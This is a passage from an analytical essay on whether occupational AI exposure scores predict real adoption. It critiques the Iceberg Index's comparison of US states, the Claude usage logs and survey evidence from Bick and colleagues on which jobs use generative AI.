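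Easy access has not produced universal use, though. Bick and colleagues describe adoption among US workers as widespread but shallow, because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Adoption therefore still lags behind capability, or at least falls short of it. An exposure score for an occupation cannot explain why workers who do very similar work differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

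### Whether the scores are right

The 2023 ratings predate the conversations in Anthropic's reports, and the agreement between the two suggests that the ratings were at least partly accurate. An index can still overstate or understate capability.

A fixed exposure score becomes too low as AI improves. Lund and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, to estimate that the best models improved by about 26 per cent between the 2023 scores and mid-2026. Older indices have become even more outdated. The ILO brief notes that the experts behind Frey and Osborne's automation index assumed that most creative and social work would stay out of reach. Adoption in 2026 might therefore exceed the limit implied by the 2023 scores even if people use AI only where it works, and some of the 3 per cent of Claude use on unexposed tasks may come from work that newer models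 have learned to do.

Scores can also be too high. Mouchel and colleagues (May 2026) compared theoretical exposure with observed Claude use by industry and found that both the 2023 scores and new ones from a current model were often far above actual use. When models had to base their ratings on news articles and research abstracts, the scores fell, and their correlation with use across occupations rose by 3.5 to 9.2 per cent, depending on the model.

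Mouchel and colleagues call the excess of exposure scores over actual use a systematic over-prediction. But if capability comes before adoption, the same excess is expected, and it may only mean that the index is ahead of events. The size of the gap cannot settle which reading is right. Grounding the ratings in news may not settle it either, because articles about companies deploying AI inform the rater about adoption as well as capability, and that alone could move the scores closer to use. Better evidence that some of the excess is error comes from tasks that the grounded and ungrounded methods labelled differently. Human and AI judges preferred the grounded label in over 72 per cent of these cases.

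A defender can reply that the forecast needs only the order of the jobs, and raters agree much more on the order than on exposure levels. That is fair, but the defender can then no longer call exposure a "ceiling" on adoption, because a ranking doesn't set an upper limit.

### From ceiling to forecast

Even if the arguments about quality, delay and measurement are all correct, they show only that no job's use of AI can exceed its score, that the score came before adoption, and that use remains some way below the score. Adoption could still develop in very different ways, as in the invented example below, where each figure is a percentage of the job's tasks.

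| Job | Ceiling | Use now | Nothing changes | Both close half the gap | Secretary closes a tenth, teacher half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical secretary | 80 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 17 |
| Teacher | 40 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

No future breaks a ceiling, but only one has the secretary adopting faster than the teacher. To get that result, the forecaster has to add a rule for how use moves:

later use = use now + k × (ceiling − use now)

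Here k is the share of the gap that closes over the period. If k is the same for both jobs, the job with the higher ceiling moves ahead. If rules on patient records hold the secretary's k down to 0.1 while the teacher's is 0.5, the order reverses. The catch-up premise is, in effect, that k is above zero and does not fall much as scores rise, but the scores contain no information about k.

Massenkoff and McCrory accept this premise. Their chart shows theoretical exposure in blue and observed exposure in red, and they write that "the red area will grow to cover the blue" as capabilities advance and adoption spreads, but they give no date or rate. Taken literally, their claim means that people will eventually use AI for every feasible task, which goes well beyond the paper's evidence.

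The 97 per cent figure cannot provide that evidence, because it measures the share of AI use that falls on feasible tasks, while the forecast depends on the share of feasible tasks for which people will use AI. Similarly, nearly every book that people borrow from a library is in its catalogue, but many books in the catalogue are never borrowed.

Some evidence suggests that adoption catches up with capability. AI use among British workers grew more where Henseke and colleagues' exposure scores were higher. Use of Claude is also broadening. The ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of Claude.ai traffic in February, The Decoder reports, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. But this fall is weak support, because the top tasks would lose share whether people took up neglected high-scoring tasks or simply did more of the moderately popular ones.

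A task with a high exposure score and no observed use is hard to interpret, as one of Massenkoff and McCrory's examples shows. The 2023 ratings give full exposure to "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies", but the researchers never saw Claude do it. They think the rating is correct because a language model could in theory speed the task up. They list legal constraints, special software and human checking among the things that slow adoption in general.

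Clinics may not have started using AI for refills yet, in which case the high score is a good forecast. The rating may also be too generous. A model can draft the message to the pharmacy, but a licensed prescriber normally has to authorise the refill, and the model would need access to the patient's record. The rubric's own worked examples give prescribing antihistamines only the label for tasks that need extra software. Or clinics may already be using a different company's product. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, usage logs reflect one platform's users, and suitable tasks can go unused because of limited access, integration costs or low demand. Claude's logs would look the same in all three cases, but the first implies that adoption is coming, the second that it must wait for software or a change in the rules, and the third that it has already happened.

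Obstacles like these don't necessarily defeat the catch-up premise, which claims only a rough order. If they were spread evenly across high-scoring and low-scoring jobs, k would vary from job to job, but higher-scoring jobs would still tend to gain more. The premise becomes doubtful if the obstacles are concentrated in high-scoring jobs. There is some reason to expect this, because many of those jobs are in finance, administration and the professions, where records are confidential and someone has to sign off on the result.

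Claude users expect AI to improve at a similar pace in more and less exposed jobs. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 of them and asked what share of their work AI could do alone, now and in 12 months. Close to six in ten chose a higher band for next year. People in more and less exposed jobs differed on how much AI could already do, but their expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly uniform". The respondents are far from typical, since about 30 per cent work in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4 per cent of US employment. They were also forecasting what AI will be able to do, not how much it will be used. If they are right and capability rises by a similar amount in every job, that rise won't help predict who will adopt AI next.

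### An index that never guesses too low

Defenders of exposure indices often point out that scores are ahead of adoption in many places and behind it in few. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) say that such a pattern among US states validates their index as a leading indicator. A thought experiment shows why the pattern is not enough to show that an index predicts adoption.

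In the earlier table of five invented occupations, every score, read as a percentage, is above current use. Paralegals score 90 and 40 per cent of them use AI, while roofers score 10 and 4 per cent use it. A second index that gave all five jobs 100 would be at least as good as the first if judged by asymmetry alone, because its scores could never fall below use. But it could not be used to predict which job will adopt AI next, and it would add nothing to a regression of later use on the scores, because a score that is the same for every job cannot explain differences between jobs.

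No researcher would publish the second index, but generous raters make any index more like it. A researcher who cites the asymmetry as evidence that an index predicts adoption therefore has to show that it does not arise because the scores are high overall.

Finding few underestimates is informative when an index rates enough tasks as unexposed that later use could contradict it. The 2023 raters marked about half of all tasks as unexposed, and only 3 per cent of Claude's use fell on those tasks. An index that gave every task the top score would put 100 per cent of use on feasible tasks, but only because it rated every task feasible.

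High scores do not run the same risk of being proved wrong. If workers in a job that scores 90 hardly use AI, a defender of the index can always reply that adoption is on its way. That reply can be tested only if someone says how much of the gap between the score and actual use should close, and by when.

### Who claims foresight

Chopra and colleagues make the strongest claim but qualify it heavily. They call the Iceberg Index a leading indicator, but they also say it does not predict adoption timelines or job losses. It measures "maximum technical exposure", counting a skill if AI has shown the capability in at least one setting. They state the catch-up premise only as a condition, asking where AI might reach "if adoption follows patterns observed in technology sectors". They compare the index to a map of earthquake risk zones, which shows which places are at risk but not when earthquakes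 will happen. The comparison is a little generous, because seismologists can check their maps against a long record of earthquakes, and researchers on AI exposure have no such record.

The OECD describes its capability gap as a forward-looking measure of how AI may affect work over the next 5 to 10 years. It does not predict job losses, saying that actual impacts will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice. The index compares occupations with what AI can do at present. Using it to look ahead therefore means assuming either that use will move towards today's capabilities, or that occupations will stay in roughly the same order as AI improves.

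The ILO calls exposure measures "early warning indicators" of where the content of jobs is likely to change. Its brief advises governments to treat them as signals of potential transformation, not as forecasts of job losses, and to combine them with adoption surveys and data on employment and wages. It also says the measures do not show whether adoption will occur or how quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the word "early", which implies that the change usually follows.

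Press coverage tends to drop these conditions. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article, presented Massenkoff and McCrory's results under a headline that called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" absolutely possible. In the study, the phrase describes a scenario the method could detect, in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3 to 6 per cent. The study found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers.

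Lund and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, take the most sceptical position of the four organisations. They write that even scores updated to match current models "will always be signals, not forecasts", because exposure measures feasibility and a firm's decision to adopt depends on much more. They think policymakers can use exposure scores to decide where to look, but that better forecasts would need measures that researchers update, version and validate over time. They advise governments to prepare several scenarios, each with a clear trigger for action, so that policy does not depend on one set of scores being right.

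## The Iceberg Index and its claim of asymmetry

The argument from asymmetry rests mainly on one comparison of US states, which Chopra and colleagues from MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two state governments published in October 2025. They ranked the states by exposure and by use of Claude, but the comparison used only a small part of the index.

### How the index works

Chopra and colleagues start from software that people can already obtain, whereas most recent indices rely on a rater's judgement of what a model could do. They collected more than 13,000 AI tools from the workflow service Zapier, the directory OpenTools, and connectors written for the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to link language models to other programs). A language model inferred from each tool's description which skills the tool can perform. The researchers gave the model 600 occupations as examples,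 kept 300 back to check it, and reviewed its answers by hand, but they do not report its accuracy on those 300.

A skill counts as automatable if a tool exists that a language model could use for the work. This avoids one weakness of the 2023 rubric, which can rate an occupation as exposed because of software that nobody has written. But a listing in a directory shows only that someone has published a tool. The tool may work badly or have no users, and product descriptions tend to be flattering.

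To represent human workers, the researchers use O\*NET's profiles of 923 occupations. These rate the importance and required level of 35 skills (such as programming), 41 work activities (such as analysing data) and 33 areas of knowledge (such as accounting) for each job. They take the number of people in each occupation and their pay from census data and official wage statistics.

The last step weights skills by pay. An occupation's score is the share of its pay that goes with automatable skills, and a state's score is the same share calculated across all its wages. Chopra and colleagues describe this weighting in words but do not give a full formula. As an invented example, a state has 100 clerks who earn $40,000 each, and AI tools cover skills worth 30 per cent of their pay. It also has 100 nurses who earn $80,000 each, with 5 per cent covered. The exposed pay is $1.2 million for the clerks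 and $0.4 million for the nurses, out of total wages of $12 million, so the state scores 13.3 per cent. A plain average over the 200 workers would be higher, at 17.5 per cent, because the nurses earn more and have less exposure. In their list of frequently asked questions, Chopra and colleagues warn against reading a score of 12 per cent as 12 per cent of jobs.

The index has two versions. The Surface Index covers only computing and technology work, such as software engineering and data science, and comes to 2.2 per cent of US wage value, or about $211 billion. The full Iceberg Index extends the method to administrative, financial and professional work and averages 11.7 per cent, or about $1.2 trillion. The name comes from this difference, with technology jobs as the visible tip. Neither version includes robots.

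The Surface Index probably measures little more than the size of a state's technology payroll. Chopra and colleagues spread the $211 billion over 1.9 million technology workers, or about $111,000 each, which is close to a full salary in that field. If 1.9 million is a headcount, the index counts nearly all of their pay as exposed, and a state's score depends mainly on how many technology workers it has.

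The two versions rank the states differently. Washington (4.2 per cent), Virginia (3.6) and California (3.0) lead on the Surface Index. On the full index, Delaware, South Dakota and Utah all score higher than California because they have many financial or administrative jobs. Tennessee scores 1.3 per cent on the Surface Index and 11.6 per cent on the full index. In Chopra and colleagues' charts, a state's rank by GDP explains 35 per cent of the variation in Surface Index rank but only 4 per cent of the variation in full index rank.

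### The comparison of states

Chopra and colleagues report two checks on the index. The first tests whether people move between occupations with similar skill profiles, and does not involve AI. The result is 85 per cent, but the paper defines this figure in two ways. In the text, it is the share of common career moves that link two very similar occupations. In the caption of the accompanying chart, it is the share of very similar pairs that people do move between. A method that rated every pair of occupations as similar would score 100 per cent by the text's definition and badly by the caption's. Under either definition, the check tests only the description of jobs. A researcher could describe every job's skills perfectly and still be wrong about which skills AI can perform.

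The second check compares the Surface Index with actual use. The usage data come from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which divides each state's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. A value of 1 means a state uses Claude as much as its population would suggest. The District of Columbia had the highest value (3.82), followed by Utah (3.78), and the lowest state value was 0.21. The report sorts the states and the District into four tiers by these values. Chopra and colleagues merged the two middle tiers, then checked whether each state fell into the same one of the three groups on both rankings.

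The results were as follows:

- 69 per cent of states fell into the same group on both. Washington, California and Colorado were at the top of each ranking, and Wyoming, Mississippi and Alaska at the bottom.
- 18 per cent were in a higher group on the index than on use. Texas and North Carolina are the examples.
- 13 per cent were in a lower group on the index than on use. Chopra and colleagues name none of them.

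*The Iceberg Index* says that its index is "occasionally" higher than use and "rarely" lower, and that this asymmetry "validates the Index as a leading indicator". The index is higher than use five percentage points more often than it is lower.

In this comparison, "higher" refers only to rank. The Surface Index is a percentage of wages and the Claude measure is a ratio of two shares, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Texas counts as an overestimate because it ranked higher on one measure than on the other. By contrast, the gap Massenkoff and McCrory found between theoretical and observed exposure is a difference between two shares of the same job's tasks.

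### Seven misses against five

Chopra and colleagues print percentages but no table of states, so any count is a reconstruction. The percentages fit 39 states exactly: 27 matches, 7 overestimates and 5 underestimates. That total also agrees with their statement that the three groups were balanced and that 8 of 13 leading states and 9 of 13 aspiring states (the bottom group) matched, since three groups of 13 make 39. But the paper also refers to all 50 states, and Appel and colleagues' tiers contain 13, 12, 13 and 13 states, including the District of Columbia. Merging the middle two gives a group of 25, which is not balanced. With all 51, the nearest counts are 35, 9 and 7, although 7 out of 51 rounds to 14 per cent instead of 13. (A total of 45 would fit the percentages too, but not three groups of 13.)

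On the first two counts, the numbers of overestimates and underestimates differ by only two states. If both kinds of miss were equally likely, 12 misses would split at least as unevenly as seven to five about 77 per cent of the time, and 16 would split at least as unevenly as nine to seven about 80 per cent of the time (two-sided binomial test). With 12 misses, the split would have to be at least ten to two to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

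The 69 per cent is better evidence. If the Surface Index were unrelated to Claude use, about 33 per cent of states would still fall in the same group on both measures with three groups of 13, and about 37 per cent with groups of 13, 25 and 13. The actual agreement is a little over halfway from chance to a perfect match, so the index describes fairly well which states use Claude most.

The asymmetry has a deeper problem than the small numbers, because the arithmetic of rankings limits how lopsided the misses can be. If both rankings put 13 states in each group, numbered 1 for the bottom, 2 for the middle and 3 for the top, the group numbers add up to 78 in both. When one state is a group higher on the index than on use, some other state must therefore be lower. The total steps up and down must be equal, whatever the quality of the index.

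With 39 states in equal groups, only one arrangement fits the published figures:

| | Top group on index | Middle group on index | Bottom group on index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top group on use** | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| **Middle group on use** | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| **Bottom group on use** | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Counting the misses by size shows how they balance:

| | Out by one group | Out by two groups | States | Total steps |
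|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Index higher than use** | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| **Index lower than use** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Overestimates outnumber underestimates by two, so the large misses must include two more underestimates than overestimates. In this reconstruction, 4 of the 13 states with the heaviest Claude use were in the bottom third of the Surface Index. This kind of error is serious for a measure meant to warn of adoption before it happens. It also matches Chopra and colleagues' description of the underestimated states as having high use and low index values. Large underestimates also outnumber large overestimates with all 51, where nine small overestimates balance five small underestimates and two large ones, which count double.

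Chopra and colleagues do not say that they used equal groups for both rankings, and unequal groups would make the asymmetry even less meaningful. If they put 20 states in the top group on the index but only 13 in the top group on use, at least seven states would count as overestimates, however well the index worked. The net number of upward steps depends entirely on the group sizes, which the researchers choose.

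The cut-offs between usage tiers add some noise. The lowest state in Appel and colleagues' middle tiers had a value of 0.43, and the highest state in the bottom tier had 0.42. A few extra conversations in the sample could have moved a state across that line and turned a match into a miss, or the reverse, which matters when the margin is only two states.

### What the test compared

Even a large and reliable asymmetry would not show that high index values precede adoption, because both measures describe the same few months. Anthropic published the usage report on 15 September 2025, using conversations from August. Chopra and colleagues also consulted O\*NET in August, and dated their paper 16 October. In a state with high exposure and low use in August, use might have risen later or stayed low. Finding out would require a later measurement of use, which the paper lacks.

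The Surface Index is also an odd candidate for a leading indicator, since its developers describe it as covering the occupations where AI use is now concentrated. Chopra (2026), in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, likewise says that it captures exposure visible in today's adoption patterns. To show that use is concentrated in computing, the Iceberg paper cites the same Anthropic report that later supplies the test data, so some agreement between the index and the data was likely from the start. Anthropic (2026) found that a much simpler measure, the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations, accounts by itself for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per person across states. Chopra and colleagues do not report whether the Surface Index improves on that measure.

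The Iceberg Index never compares its full index with use, although that index produces the 11.7 per cent figure and most of the policy advice. A few figures suggest it would do worse. The full index gives nearly the same score to Virginia (12.5 per cent), Iowa (12.2) and Tennessee (11.6). In August 2025, however, the Claude value was 1.57 for Virginia, between 0.43 and 0.70 for Tennessee, and no higher than 0.42 for Iowa. Virginians therefore used Claude at least three and a half times as much per person as Iowans.

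Three states are too few to show how well the full index matches use, and if Iowa is about to catch up, a leading indicator should differ from current use there. But the forecast that Iowa will catch up needs its own evidence. The 69 per cent comes from an index of technology jobs, while the interesting claim is about office work in states with few technology jobs. Chopra and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their evidence on adoption comes from the technology sector and may not capture how adoption develops elsewhere.

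The size of the full index is uncertain too. Chopra and colleagues call their estimates of immediate exposure conservative, because they count tools already on the market and leave out abilities that the best models have shown only in tests. Elsewhere, they say that their method sets an upper bound and may overstate exposure in the near term, because it assumes that a skill AI can perform in one occupation carries over to others. Both can be true of different steps in the calculation, but the errors run in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger. The assumption about skills matters most outside technology. A tool that summarises software documentation well may be no use for patient notes, or a hospital may not allow staff to use it for them. If skills transfer badly, much of the difference between 2.2 and 11.7 per cent may be exposure that does not exist yet.

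### The case for the leading-indicator reading

Chopra and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper than in the sentence about validation. They describe the evidence as correlational and say that agreement with present use does not prove that exposure drives outcomes. They say they are not forecasting adoption timelines, and their FAQ explains that the index leaves out employers' decisions, regulation, economic incentives and future improvements in AI. They call it a map of where AI and human skills overlap "today". In the paper, they criticize ordinary workforce statistics for missing this overlap "before adoption crystallizes", but the milder abstract on MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg* page omits those words.

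*The Iceberg Index* defends its measure by arguing that policymakers cannot wait for causal evidence of disruption before they prepare for it. That is reasonable advice for governments, which may have to plan on weak evidence. But testing a leading indicator requires only later data on AI use, not causal evidence.

Chopra's 2026 article offers a better argument for why such an index could be a leading indicator. AI takes over individual skills within a job while the job title, salary and number of employees stay the same, so job statistics will show the change late, and a measure built on skills could pick it up sooner. Chopra supports this by noting that GDP, income per person and unemployment each explain no more than about five per cent of the variation in the full index across states. This shows that the index varies in ways those statistics don't capture, but not that it predicts change,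 because random numbers would be just as unrelated to GDP.

It is also reasonable to expect Texas and North Carolina to catch up. Texas was in the upper-middle tier for Claude use, so it can only have counted as an overestimate if it ranked in the top group on the Surface Index, which means it has a lot of technology work. Programmers in Austin do much the same job as programmers in Seattle, so if those in Seattle already rely on Claude, those in Austin probably will too, unless their employers forbid it or have chosen a different product.

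Later data on Texas can be read either way. According to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026), Microsoft estimates the share of residents aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. Lichtenberg's *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (2026) reports that Texas ranked fourth in the country by this measure in early 2026, at 35.4 per cent, ahead of California at 34.1. The Surface Index implied a high rank. However, Microsoft's figure covers any use by anyone of working age, including students, and the Texas county with the highest share, Brazos, is home to Texas A&M University. It is also a single reading, so it cannot show that use in Texas rose. Texans may have been using AI heavily all along, but through products other than Claude. In that case the index did not overestimate Texas, but it matched existing adoption in 2025 rather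 than predicting later growth.

Claude use in Texas did not surge, according to Anthropic's data. UT Austin's *What Texas Is Telling Us About AI* ranks the state 24th, with a value of 0.76, in Anthropic's January 2026 dataset, which covers conversations from November. In August, Texas was in a tier from 0.71 to 0.88. Some rise was likely because states with low use were catching up with the rest. Anthropic estimated that a state's distance from a value of 1 shrank by roughly a quarter in those three months. By that estimate, a state starting at 0.71, the lowest value Texas could have had, would have reached about 0.77 by November without any effect from its exposure. Texas therefore did no better than an average state with the same starting value, and did worse if it started above 0.71.

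One state over three months is very little evidence, and the general catch-up has since slowed. Anthropic (2026) estimated in March that, at the latest pace, states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, up from two to five in its January estimate. A later rise in Texas, or in any other state whose score was higher than its use would suggest, would count in favour of the index only if it were larger than this general catch-up. To check, one could pair each of these states with a state that had the same Claude use in August 2025 but a lower Surface Index, and see which gained more. Anthropic publishes the usage figures by state, but an outsider would also need Chopra and colleagues' list of which states fell into which group.

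## How closely exposure matches where AI is used now

Texas ranks fourth among US states for AI use by Microsoft's estimate and 24th by Anthropic's. Gaps like this are common because different measures of adoption count different things. How well an exposure index appears to match adoption therefore depends partly on which adoption measure is used.

### Surveys of workers, surveys of firms and product logs

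A survey of workers includes people who don't use AI, so it can estimate the share of workers in a job who do. The answers depend on how the questions are worded and on whether respondents notice the AI they use. Bick and colleagues define generative AI for their respondents and name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. They treat their figures as a lower bound because people may overlook AI built into other software.

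The wording of a survey question can more than double the share of workers who report using AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* uses a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. Interviewers asked about AI that simplifies complex mental tasks, giving ChatGPT as an example, and about 12 per cent of workers in 35 European countries said they used it at work. In a telephone survey of EU workers in 2024 and 2025, 30 per cent said they had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in the past year.

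Firm surveys record whether a business uses AI at all. Eurostat counts an enterprise as an adopter if it uses at least one AI technology, so a firm where one person uses AI counts the same as a firm where everyone does. On this measure, 13.5 per cent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. Firm and worker surveys still broadly agree about where AI is used. Golo Henseke, who wrote the European study, compared them across 303 combinations of industry and country and found a correlation of 0.86.

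Product logs record what people did with a tool without relying on their memory. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, matched each of 200,000 conversations with the Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 to the work activities it involved. Logs are far more detailed than surveys, but they leave out people who don't use the product and usually don't include users' occupations.

Logs also count conversations instead of people. Bick and colleagues express the number of conversations about a task as the product of the task's share of the economy's work, the share of workers who use AI for it, and the number of conversations per use. Suppose 100 people draft contracts and half of them use AI, with one conversation each. Another 200 people debug code, and a quarter of them use AI, with four conversations each. The logs will show 50 conversations about contracts and 200 about debugging,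 although the adoption rate for contracts is twice as high.

### Whose conversations the logs contain

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared the occupations in Claude's logs with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of employment but account for 32 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52 per cent on the channel that businesses connect to their own software. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 per cent of jobs and account for 0.7 per cent of conversations.

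Some of this imbalance reflects real differences in adoption, since programmers do use AI more than cooks. The rest comes from who chooses Claude, which depends on prices, business contracts and how useful the product is for a given kind of work. The mix also changes over time. In the 14 months between Anthropic's first and fifth data releases, 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut think changes in the user base explain this better than gains in capability, because Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, during that period.

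To correct for some occupations being over- or under-represented in AI conversations, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of jobs. An occupation with 30 per cent of conversations and 3 per cent of jobs has a ratio of 10, so its score is divided by 10. Massenkoff and McCrory had linked their measure of observed exposure to official projections of job growth. The correction reduces that link from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points of projected growth for each standard deviation of exposure. In Yin and Ogut's estimates of employment since 2022, the correction shrinks the link with exposure by 93 per cent when the measure comes from Claude's logs, and by 42 per cent when it comes from Copilot, whose users are more representative of the workforce.

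The correction suits studies of exposure better than studies of adoption, because it removes programmers' heavier use of AI along with their preference for Claude. Yin and Ogut point out that applying it to a plain count of conversations would leave only the number of jobs in each occupation. Their reweighted ranking puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top, where the original had statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. But in Bick and colleagues' survey, which does not depend on any one product, 81 per cent of computer programmers use generative AI at work, compared with 30 per cent of customer service representatives. The original ranking is closer to adoption on that comparison. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range.

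Logs from different companies also disagree about tasks. Bick and colleagues compared the share of AI use that falls on each of 332 work activities in their survey and in logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. No two of the four sources have a correlation above 0.4:

| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
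| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The ranks agree better than the shares because a few very large categories dominate the logs. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15 per cent of OpenAI's conversations, but only 2.4 per cent of American workers are in occupations that list it as a task. Many more people edit, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report, and the software that classifies conversations can't detect the larger task. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse some data, the right O\*NET activity is researching a topic in the professor's field. The classifier will probably choose data analysis, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

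The survey also misses some AI use because it offers each worker only ten activities. Editing, for example, makes up only 0.1 per cent of the AI use it records. Neither source gives the true distribution, but the disagreement shrinks when the researchers group activities more broadly. With nine categories, OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares correlate at 0.94, although Microsoft's still do not match either.

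The misclassification matters for the finding that 97 per cent of Claude use falls on tasks that raters considered feasible in 2023. If a roofer asks Claude to polish a price quote, the conversation is probably classified as writing or editing, which suits a language model and tends to be rated as exposed. The logs can therefore match the task ratings without showing which occupations are using AI. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built from chat logs, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate.

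### A survey of American workers

Bick and colleagues instead ask workers directly, through the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that copies many questions from the government's monthly employment survey. They ran four waves of about 5,000 people each between August 2025 and May 2026, and the adoption figures cover nearly 14,000 workers. Respondents type in their job title and see the ten O\*NET activities that matter most in that occupation. They tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and those who use generative AI at work then say which activities it regularly helps with.

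The respondents come from a commercial panel of paid online survey takers, who may use AI more than other people do. Bick and colleagues weight the sample to match the workforce. They also report that their earlier estimates of ChatGPT use agree with a survey that drew its sample from a list of addresses and included people without internet access. This agreement makes bias in the overall estimate less likely, but there could still be bias within particular jobs.

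Bick and colleagues report that 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it, but in about 60 per cent of occupations, fewer than half do. Adoption is lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3 per cent of tasks have an adoption rate above 50 per cent, and none exceeds 70 per cent. In the occupations with the highest adoption rates, nearly everyone uses AI, but different people use it for different parts of the job.

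Bick and colleagues compared these adoption rates with the older exposure scores, including a pre-chatbot score from 2018 that rated how well tasks suited machine learning. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score explains.

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 rubric, direct exposure only (α) | 5% | 7% |
| 2023 rubric, half weight for added software (β) | 40% | 34% |
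| 2023 rubric, full weight for added software (ζ) | 50% | 44% |
| Webb's patent index | 23% | – |
| Felten and colleagues' ability index | 53% | – |
| 2018 machine-learning score | 0.6% | – |

The quoted range for occupations, 5 to 53 per cent, leaves out the 2018 score. The best score dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and is not specific to chatbots.

Alpha's poor result is surprising, because the tasks it counts drew most of the Claude traffic. Chatbots have since gained abilities, such as reading files and searching the web, that the 2023 rubric credited to added software. By 2025, many tasks no longer needed that software, which would favour zeta. Alpha is also the noisiest of the three measures. GPT-4's alpha ratings, which Bick and colleagues use, correlated at only 0.22 with the human ratings.

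Zeta's 50 per cent figure also partly reflects hindsight. Eloundou and colleagues preferred beta, and a forecaster who followed their advice in 2023 would have explained only 40 per cent of the variation across occupations.

The scores explain much less of the variation among individual workers than among occupations. Suppose that 30 per cent of people use AI in one occupation and 60 per cent in another of the same size. A score that ranks the second above the first explains all of the difference between the two occupations. It explains only 9 per cent of the variation among the workers, because both occupations have many users and many non-users. In Bick and colleagues' data, a worker's exact occupation explains about 18 per cent of the variation in who uses AI, and the best exposure scores explain 8 to 9 per cent.

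Differences between people explain more of AI use than differences between tasks do. The task explains 11 per cent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding each person's general tendency to use AI raises that to 44 per cent, while age, sex, race and education add almost nothing. An exposure index cannot capture these differences between people because it gives everyone who does the same work the same score.

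### Clerical jobs and jobs with autonomy

To find where exposure and adoption diverge most, Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line through the occupations, with zeta on one axis and adoption on the other, and measured how far each occupation falls from it. These are some of the largest gaps:

| Occupation | Workers using AI | Rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
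| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% | 20.6% |

The fitted rates come from a line through the middle of the data, not from anyone's forecasts. The occupations below the line must therefore balance those above it, much as the misses balanced in the ranking of US states. The table shows which kinds of job fall on each side, but it can't show whether exposure overstates adoption more often than it understates it.

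A job's adoption rate can be well above its exposure score because the score is a share of tasks and the adoption rate is a share of workers. If AI suits a fifth of a construction equipment operator's tasks, every operator could use it for those tasks, and the adoption rate would be 100 per cent.

The clerical shortfall is the more reliable of the two patterns. It appears in many clerical jobs, and Adhikari (2026) also finds it in different data. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* compares seven exposure measures with Claude use in 586 occupations. Use in computing jobs was far higher than their scores implied, while office and administrative jobs had the largest average shortfall. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, compliance rules and limited technical skills keep clerical workers from using AI more.

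Adhikari's overall correlations are modest, at 0.22 to 0.36 for the amount of use and 0.49 to 0.64 for how occupations rank. Two features of the data probably lower them. The usage figure is an occupation's share of all conversations, so it partly reflects how many people do the job. The comparison also drops occupations with no match in the Claude data. These tend to have low exposure scores, so dropping them weakens the easy contrast between desk jobs and manual jobs.

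The jobs above the line are harder to interpret. Bick and colleagues say that people in these jobs tend to have a lot of autonomy, so they can try new tools without asking permission, and that they gain more from working faster. That is plausible for chief executives and special education teachers, but less convincing for laundry workers and shuttle drivers, who are also on the list. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so a list of the largest gaps will tend to include occupations whose small samples happened to contain many users. Some of these figures would probably be lower in a larger survey.

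### Europe and Britain

The European study tests the autonomy explanation more directly because Eurofound asked workers about their autonomy. The data come from about 36,600 face-to-face interviews, mostly in the first half of 2024. Henseke gave each worker an exposure score based on occupation, then looked at what strengthened or weakened the link between exposure and AI use among employees with the same score.

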